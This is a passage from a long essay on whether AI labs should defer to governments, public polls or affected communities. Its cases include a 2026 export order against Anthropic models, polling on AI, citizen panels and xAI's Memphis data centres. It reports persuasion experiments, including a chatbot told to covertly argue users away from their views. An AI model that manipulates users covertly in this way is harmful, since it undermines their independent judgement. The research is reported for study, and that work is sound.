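Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. Four House members, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government names an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed him to skip it.

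Anthropic complied with the order but called it wrong in the same statement. It argued that no lab could release anything new if the government recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to bring Fable back with filters that blocked more cybersecurity work and would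 temporarily send some ordinary coding tasks to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release. Neither side explained which of these changes persuaded the officials.

### Did Anthropic owe compliance?

Anthropic might have had to comply because the order was legitimate, because it was lawful, or only because disobeying would have been punished.

A threat of punishment gives people a reason to comply, but not a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dictator's child who gives orders that his father's government will enforce with violence. People would be wise to obey him, though he has no authority over them. If Lutnick's threat had been Anthropic's only reason to comply, the company would have done nothing wrong by leaving Mythos on for a few foreign engineers, as long as it was sure nobody would find out.

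Whether the order was lawful would have mattered more, since on Christiano's theory a lawful order carries out what the legislature decided. But if Congress never gave the department power over remote access, Lutnick was making policy by himself, and Anthropic could have refused without overriding anyone's equal say.

Anthropic stood to gain from a narrow reading of the statute, and a company that obeys only the orders it considers lawful is again putting its own judgement above everyone else's, this time about the law. Courts exist to settle such disputes, which is a good reason to obey a doubtful order while somebody challenges it, unless obeying would itself do serious wrong. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a court on June 23 to strike the order down. Switching off two models for less than three weeks did harm, and Axios reports that it weakened the cyber defences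 of American allies, but it probably did not violate anybody's basic rights.

Raz's test gives a split result. Officials probably knew more than Anthropic about Chinese and Russian intelligence services. Anthropic probably knew more about the jailbreak, though it was judging its own product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter, according to Reuters. The government's reported approval a few days earlier also makes its sudden alarm harder to believe. The breadth of the order is difficult to justify too, because concern about Russian spies does not obviously require licences for all Canadians, although spies can use Canadian accounts.

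Anthropic therefore probably had a duty to comply, but only for a time, and more out of respect for the courts and Congress than for Lutnick's judgement. That duty still allowed it to say publicly that he was wrong.

### Discretion, secrecy and retaliation

The episode also gives critics of deference some of their best evidence. Lutnick imposed, narrowed and withdrew the order on his own determination. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that when he let partners back in by letter, he kept the right to change the terms again. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

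The same discretion can turn a request into something close to a command. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, the president had issued an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which labs could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not volunteer. Congress has not decided the matter, so a lab that volunteers after hearing Kessler's statement is not deferring to a decision of Congress.

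In the administration's defence, legislatures delegate power because they are slow and cannot foresee everything, and a dangerous model could do its damage in days. Delegation fits Christiano's theory well when the legislature has chosen the aim and officials fill in the details. In 2018, Congress chose the aim of keeping sensitive technology away from hostile states. But whether this aim covered typing questions into a model was more than a detail, and the pending bill suggests that Congress had not settled it.

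Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are carrying out the public's aims. Christiano once thought it was enough that officials were doing so, but a critic, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need a reasonable basis for believing that they are, and some warning when they stop. Raz's theory includes a similar condition, which Placani describes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. People are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no technical details to judge by, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

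Officials can fairly reply that publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But they could have shown the evidence to legislators privately, and the four House members offered to attend a classified meeting. They could also have published the legal argument, which would not have helped attackers.

The charge of retaliation is more serious. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out again. If they used export law to punish Anthropic for its public stance, the order fails on both theories, because it would violate liberal rights and would not rest on any reasons Anthropic already had.

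The evidence is mixed. Anthropic was the only lab known to have received such an order, although it said rival models could do the same things. But another American company had reported the jailbreak to senior officials, and Kessler testified that the department acted on the government's own assessment of the risk. On June 26, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This suggests officials were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI was responding to a request, whereas Anthropic had faced penalties.

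Even if the motive for the order was bad, the order could still be justified if a fair-minded official with the same evidence would have issued it. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether such an official would have done so.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of a frontier model. He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety, as his pattern. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers:

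- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Officials could block a release only over those four dangers, and only after considering the test results. The law would have to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

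Lutnick's order had little of this. It concerned one of the four dangers, but the government produced no outside assessment and acted under a statute Congress wrote for exports. A law like Amodei's would do better under both theories. Elected representatives would choose which risks justify a ban, as Christiano's theory requires, and independent testing would give officials some of the technical knowledge they need to pass Raz's test. Some discretion would remain, because somebody would have to decide when a risk was "unacceptable".

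The proposal also limits what elected government could decide. Officials could not use this power to stop a model on the grounds that it would put office workers out of a job or that most voters disliked it. Amodei deals with job losses separately, through measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff.

A lab that helps write its own rules raises a further problem. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Amodei wrote that the company would put substantial money behind its legislative proposals. Christiano holds that a statute gets its authority from everyone's equal say in making it, but few citizens can finance a campaign for the law they want. Even if the proposal is a good one, a lab can't simply point to a statute as the public's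 decision if the lab paid for much of the campaign to pass it.

### Unelected governments and people without a vote

Labs sell their products in many countries, some of which have governments that nobody freely elected. Christiano's argument gives a lab no reason to defer to such a government, because its subjects had no equal say. Raz's test is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case of George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders he slows weapons production, which his own reasons favour. Taken literally, Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him.

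Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. One fix is to also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. Another is to limit authority to minimally just systems, except in a few useful areas such as traffic rules. On the second view, a lab in a dictatorship should follow the fire code in its data centre but would have no duty to hand over a dissident's conversations. It might still have to consider what the police could do to its local staff.

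An election also doesn't measure the preferences of people outside the country. Christiano thinks democratic decisions are most clearly just among people whose fundamental interests are closely linked, so that each has a roughly equal stake in the outcome. Americans may be such a group for most purposes, but a frontier model's risks and benefits extend to people in other countries. Lutnick aimed his order at foreigners, who had no vote for the Congress that passed the 2018 act or for the president who appointed him. An American official could tell Anthropic's American staff that they had been able to vote, but couldn't say the same to the company's customers in Canada.

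## The case for following majority public opinion

Even the people who can vote for Congress and the president have had little chance to vote on AI. Americans elected Trump in November 2024, before any lab had released the models now in dispute, and they were also choosing policies on prices, immigration and much else. Someone who wanted both lower taxes and slower AI couldn't vote on the two separately. The election still gives officials the right to decide, on Christiano's theory, but it doesn't show that most people agree with them about AI.

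Supporters of following public opinion argue that a lab can find out what the public wants by asking. The public bears the risks of frontier AI, and a good poll counts a cleaner's answer the same as an investor's. A large, lasting majority that includes voters of both parties is the most direct evidence available of what people want, though a single survey may only catch a passing mood. A lab that has promised society a say can hardly ignore such a majority.

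A poll has no authority, since the people who answer it have not agreed to treat the result as a decision. The argument for following majority opinion is more plausible as a claim that a lab should give that opinion heavy weight and go against it only for a very good reason.

### The polls of September 2026

Labow reports the fullest recent figures. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

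In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving "too quickly." The margin of error is wider for Republicans alone than for the full sample, probably four or five points, so the poll doesn't quite establish that most Republicans held this view. Still, few of them can have wanted AI to move faster.

The same people had little faith in politicians to handle AI. 31% approved of Trump's handling of it, and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. These answers support the complaint about elections, since a voter who wants slower AI has no obvious party to vote for.

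About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. About half thought it that important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China, which was Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown.

According to *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll CBS News published on September 18, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances, but pessimists outnumbered optimists overall.

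### "Slow", "stop" and "regulate"

The two polls are consistent, but AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace of AI, while CBS asked what should happen next. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to do anything about it.

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports that 77% thought companies should take their time with AI and "get it right the first time", even at the cost of later breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed and accepted the risk of mistakes. The second question is probably the closest any pollster has come to asking what a lab should do. But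 "careful" and "get it right" are hard to oppose, and both majorities were larger than the one that simply called the pace too fast.

Support for stopping depends heavily on the wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. A pause sounds temporary, while "stop" sounds permanent, which may explain why this result seems to contradict CBS's. In practice the difference could be small. Nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a pause on those terms might last for decades, which respondents may not have considered.

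More people want regulation than say AI is moving too fast, and they include many who like the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of people surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough. Support for strict regulation was lower in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which offered a choice between strict regulation because of the risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. There, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal regulation.

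A lab that wanted to follow the majority would first have to choose which majority to follow. If it delayed its next model by two months, it could say it had slowed down, but no poll could show whether two months was enough. A lab can't enact regulation, though it can support a bill or stop lobbying against one. The public also doesn't seem eager for labs to make these decisions. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists.

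### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with a median of about a third across the countries and 16% in South Korea. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that people in emerging economies were much more willing to trust AI than people in rich ones. But 70% of all respondents thought regulation was necessary, so Americans are typical on that point.

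In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

These surveys make it harder to argue from majority opinion for slowing AI development than for regulating it. If a lab counted everyone exposed to the risks, not only Americans, the majority for slowing down might shrink or disappear, while the majority for regulation would probably remain.

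### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason to doubt that survey answers reflect real opinions in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as the government's role in housing and electric power, many people changed sides between interviews, with no overall trend. Converse concluded that a minority held real opinions and the rest answered more or less at random because they felt they were expected to answer.

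Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels raised a second doubt in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argued that people often do have steady political views but get many of them from their party. If so, a lab that follows public opinion may really be following party leaders.

Both doubts can be tested on opinions about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a spring survey and a summer survey, and 1,241 people took part in both. Their answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same position relative to one another and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Their reports of how often they used AI had a correlation of 0.66. So their opinions were nearly as steady as their accounts of their own behaviour, and much steadier than random answers would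 be. The share who said there was too little regulation went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. People answering at random would not have moved so far in one direction, so the change looks more like a reaction to news or to actual building plans.

The majority who think AI is advancing too quickly has also lasted, at least through 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% held this view in a January Fox News poll. The share was 63% in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC found 64% after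 the lab heads had called for a slowdown and Trump had refused, and neither side seems to have changed many minds.

These figures are only roughly comparable. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave a definite answer, three-quarters said "too quickly". Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development, and voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to think it was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, the young were more worried than the old. The wording may explain some of this difference, but Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had turned against AI more sharply than others. A single year's results can mislead, since the share in Gallup's polls who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

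Achen and Bartels's argument that people take their opinions from their party's leaders fits some questions about AI better than others. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44% and 56%. The change of president might explain this reversal, and nothing about the technology does. Yet the parties hardly differed on policy. Strict regulation had the support of 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans, so on that question, at least, Republicans do not seem to be taking their opinions from Trump.

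People know less about AI than they think. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how it works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users were far more confident but scored 49%. The online sample was not random, so the exact numbers may be off.

How much the public's lack of technical knowledge matters depends on the question. People don't need to know how a model learns to choose society's aims, which is the part Christiano leaves to citizens. But their views on whether a particular safeguard works are worth very little.

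Poll questions can be unclear. Annenberg's surveyors asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and 5% of respondents expected a positive impact, 43% expected a negative one, and 30% weren't sure. A negative answer could mean that America will lose the competition or that the competition itself is bad. Annenberg's press release described the question as one about relations with China.

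It is harder to tell how much people care. AP-NORC asked about priorities within AI policy, not about how AI compares with issues such as the cost of living. But the share of Americans who told the Rutgers researchers that AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Even so, many people still don't connect AI with their vote. When asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, a higher share than on any other issue.

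If voters treat AI as a low priority, the claim that labs must give way is weaker, because people may tolerate a pace of development they dislike in exchange for something else they want. The low priority also strengthens the complaint about elections, because politicians can safely ignore a sincere majority if AI decides few votes.

Converse's doubt therefore does not hold for the general direction of American opinion, which is towards slower development and more supervision, though it has more force on the details. His critics would add that some of the instability he found came from vague survey questions rather than from respondents lacking real opinions, as Achen himself argued in 1975.

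### When the lab also makes the persuader

Even a sincere opinion may be a poor guide if the lab helped produce it. Companies have always advertised, but a frontier lab also makes a product that talks with its customers and is very good at changing minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled humans. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

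The model's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it says. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

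The effect faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the humans' had vanished altogether.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion, which is closer to what a dishonest lab might try than a debate with each user. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed the chatbot to argue subtly against some users' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. They chose this topic partly because AI developers have an interest in it. Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that has studied basic income as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

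Eight weeks of this shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The shift was barely detectable on a finer scale of attitudes. In another group, a single open conversation about the policy with a chatbot that argued against their view shifted support by 21 points.

The covert method failed mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw basic income mentioned.

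This is consistent with Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasive power models show in experiments has yet to appear in real politics. There is also little sign that chatbots are making people more favorable toward AI itself. Rutgers reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in less than two years, while anger about the technology grew by more than half over the same period.

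A secret campaign of this kind could not have produced a gap of 64% to 8%, and could not easily close one. An open campaign is a bigger worry. If a lab persuaded people in long conversations and commissioned a poll the same week, it might get the consent it wanted, even if the effect faded before the next election. That is a good reason to require that a majority last before a lab relies on it, and that someone else do the polling.

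The largest companies would have the most influence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements and found the models more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt a debate without lying, by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If a lab let its model argue for faster AI but not against it, and then deferred to the public, it would partly be following opinions that its own model had shaped.

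### Citizen panels

The political scientist James Fishkin accepts much of the complaint about polls. He says that an ordinary citizen, with one vote among millions, has little reason to study a difficult subject, and that many survey answers are "phantom opinions". He proposes finding out what people would think if they had a good reason to study the subject.

In a Deliberative Poll, a method Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of the public and then bring several hundred of them together, in person or online. The participants read briefing papers that people on different sides have checked for balance, talk in small moderated groups, and put agreed questions to competing experts. They then answer the original survey again, privately. Fishkin thinks the second answers show what the whole public would conclude under good conditions. Other citizen panels, such as citizens'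 assemblies, usually write joint recommendations instead.

For a lab, the advantage of a panel over a poll is that its members could consider an actual choice, such as whether to release a model that finds security flaws, and hear about the downsides of delaying it. They would also have to face the trade-offs that words like "careful" leave unstated.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the rest of the public has no reason to defer to a deliberative panel. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that a panel stops resembling the public as its members learn and change their minds. Suppose 64% of a 500-person panel arrive thinking AI is moving too fast, and after a weekend most of the panel favours a release. An outsider who still opposes the release did not hear the evidence, did not choose the members and cannot vote them out. The outsider also cannot know whether they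 would have drawn the same conclusion from that evidence. To Lafont, expecting such a person to accept the result demands blind deference, much like asking people to trust experts or a lab.

The objection does seem right about a panel's authority. People accept the verdicts of juries they did not sit on, but a jury applies a law that the legislature has already made, usually to one defendant, whereas a panel on a frontier model would be deciding what risks everyone must live with. Panels can still be useful, and Lafont values them as a way to provoke public debate, for example by showing that informed citizens reject what officials or the majority take for granted. A lab could publish a panel's reasons and see whether they persuaded anyone else.

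Another difficulty is that a panel's members have long, factual discussions, the kind in which AI was most persuasive in the persuasion experiments. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, wants AI tools to help run public consultations on a large scale. If a lab's own model wrote the briefings or moderated the groups, any change in the members' views would prove little, because the model might have persuaded them.

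### What labs have asked the public

Labs have run several exercises of this general kind. The best known is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. In it, 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and can add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers looked for statements that appealed to both of the main opinion groups in the votes, removed duplicates, and turned the rest into a constitution. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities.

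They then trained one model on each document. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the researchers measured, such as age and disability. That model remained an experiment, and the clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

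The method also left out rules that people disagreed about. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good above individual liberty and others wanted the reverse, so neither rule went in. That is a sensible way to write rules for a chatbot, but it would help little with a dispute over whether to release a model, because there the disagreement itself has to be resolved.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. In August 2025 it published the results of its own project, *Collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, it changed some passages, put off other changes and rejected the rest. The project had a more direct effect on a current product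 than Anthropic's experiment did, although OpenAI alone decided which suggestions to accept.

Meta has come closest to Fishkin's method. It worked with his laboratory at Stanford and held a forum on generative AI in 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, writes that by June 2026 this programme had grown into a consortium of companies that asks people around the world how to design AI.

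He would go further and set up a "People's Constitutional AI Council", which might eventually oversee companies rather than just advise them. He cites Taiwan as evidence that consultation rebuilds trust. Trust in the government there rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as it adopted new digital tools for consulting citizens. But Taiwan also elected a new government in those years and handled the start of the pandemic unusually well, so the tools may explain only a little of the increase.

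All these exercises were about how AI should behave once a company has decided to offer it. None covered whether to train a stronger model, release one or build a data centre, and apparently no frontier lab has put such a question to a citizen panel. Secrecy would be one obstacle, since a panel advising Anthropic on whether to restrict Mythos would have needed to hear about security flaws that nobody had yet fixed. It would have been easier to ask a panel months earlier, without revealing any secrets, what a lab should do if it ever built such a model.

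## The case for giving the people most affected a say or a veto

A poll or a citizen panel gives every opinion the same weight. Jason Haley lives about half a mile from the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres, and he told Mississippi Public Broadcasting in March 2026 that he could hear them inside his house. In a national survey, his answer would count as much as that of someone a thousand miles away whose only contact with xAI is chatting with Grok, the model it trains with that power.

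Supporters of the all-affected principle think Haley should count for more, because they hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that people want a say in whatever significantly affects their lives, because otherwise they are at the mercy of forces they barely control.

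### The all-affected principle and its rival

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its best-known defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began by pointing out that a democracy can't settle who its voters are by holding a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part. Most countries rely on territory or nationality instead. Goodin thought these were rough stand-ins for shared interests, since people who live close together usually affect one another a lot. If the interests are what matter, it seems better to decide who votes by looking at them directly.

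But whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is. Neighbours will have to live with a data centre's noise only if the township approves it. So nobody could draw up the list of voters without knowing the result, which depends on who is on the list. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Because voters can also choose what to put on the agenda, nearly everyone in the world would get a vote on nearly every subject.

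Goodin accepted this conclusion as a matter of theory. As more practical alternatives, he suggested limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms.

Another way to limit the principle is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* contrasts this with giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part. The Peruvian farmer would then have almost no influence in Michigan, but someone would have to measure the stakes.

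The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini treats these two as the leading views, ahead of the view that a say should go to people who share national or cultural ties. The all-subjected principle keeps the electorate small. For example, a country's tax law binds the people who live there, so they get a vote, but a foreigner who only loses business because of the tax does not.

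For a frontier lab, the all-subjected principle may keep the electorate too small, because neither running a noisy turbine nor releasing a model coerces anyone. The principle gives Haley a claim on the government that licenses xAI but none on xAI itself. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, argues that it picks out the wrong people whether "subjected" means bound by law or coerced. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, thinks both this principle and the all-affected principle neglect the conditions that democracy needs, and would keep the state as democracy's boundary.

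Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory. He thinks philosophers have focused too much on who gets a say, and should consider that question together with where a decision applies and which issues the group may decide. Separating the issues helps with Goodin's problem. Haley has a strong claim to influence how much noise and exhaust the plant produces, but only about the same claim as anyone else to influence whether xAI trains a stronger model.

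### Four kinds of say

People who demand "a say" for those affected may have any of these in mind:

- A right to be heard obliges whoever decides to listen first, and preferably to give reasons afterwards. The decision can still go against the people who spoke.
- Compensation pays people for a harm. It gives their wishes no weight in the decision, though it does make a harmful project more expensive.
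- A share of the vote gives affected people some of the seats or ballots, which others can outnumber.
- A veto means that the project can't go ahead without their consent.

Only a veto makes the neighbours' preference a constraint. It also changes who decides how much they are paid, as the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explained in 1972. People with a veto can name their price for giving it up or refuse to sell, while people entitled only to compensation must put up with the harm and take whatever a court or an official thinks it is worth.

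### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, began running its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in June 2024. The neighbours had no vote on it. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan explained, in remarks quoted in West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, that Elon Musk could buy the land and build because the city had already zoned it for industry.

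The fight began over the gas turbines that powered the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, said in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI had installed 35 of them without permits. The county health department said temporary turbines needed no permit. Hardiman (2025) reported in *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* that the department received more than 1,000 public comments. On July 2, 2025, it approved 15 permanent turbines. xAI told WREG that the site would have the lowest emissions of its kind in the country. The next month, Chow (2025) reported in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* on data linking the data centre to surges of pollution in a historically Black part of Memphis.

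The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit. On December 15, 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to end the appeal. The city and county mayors appoint the board's members, the Tri-State Defender noted, so residents had only indirect influence over the board. The opponents' lawyers complained that the board had never considered the legal merits of the appeal.

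By then xAI was building a second data centre, Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis, with its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator had told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers needed no air permit for up to a year. A year later regulators counted 69 of them. Gaffney put their capacity at about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

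Hundreds of people turned out in February 2026 to oppose xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. In March, the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, although no community member spoke in favour, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Residents had a right to be heard, but the board made it hard to use by meeting on an election day in Jackson, nearly three hours' drive away.

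Some of the plant's neighbours had even less say. People in Whitehaven live close enough to breathe the exhaust, but they vote in Tennessee, and Mississippi had authority over the permit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black.

The NAACP appealed against this permit too, and in April it sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. It estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and on October 19 the court refused. Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss it on October 30, and the case continues. Stan (2026) explained in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown accepted that the state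 regulator had told xAI it was exempt, but held that the court did not have to agree.

By December the neighbours had won some relief. In July xAI had agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). After the company connected to the public grid, Southaven's mayor expected the number to fall to 12 by the end of the year, and announced a 64-foot wall (The Daily Memphian, *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*). But the permanent plant is still coming. The permit board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Regulators also think xAI may have broken its water permits, and it could be fined $6.1 million (*SpaceXAI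 could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026).

The lawsuit and the grid connection probably did more for the neighbours than any of the hearings did.

### The Memphis council divides

Memphis officials were split. In August 2026 they learned of a fourth data centre, which *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom* (Blackmore, 2026) described as a surprise. The council began considering a temporary ban on new projects. An October meeting about the ban led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight, according to *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026).

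On October 20 an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then voted 7–5 to halt approvals for 135 days while it reviewed its zoning and other rules.

Supporters of the longer ban wanted time to study the effects on air, water and electricity. Some also wanted the council to set aside voting seats for experts and residents directly affected by data centres, according to the Memphis Flyer. This was a modest request for a share of the vote. The Greater Memphis Chamber, which had helped bring xAI to the city, replied that a moratorium would give away the city's competitive advantage. Mayor Paul Young presented his dealings with the company as a way to secure investment while addressing residents' concerns (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Memphis Mayor Says He's 'Not For' Elon Musk, Defends SpaceXAI Ties*, 2026).

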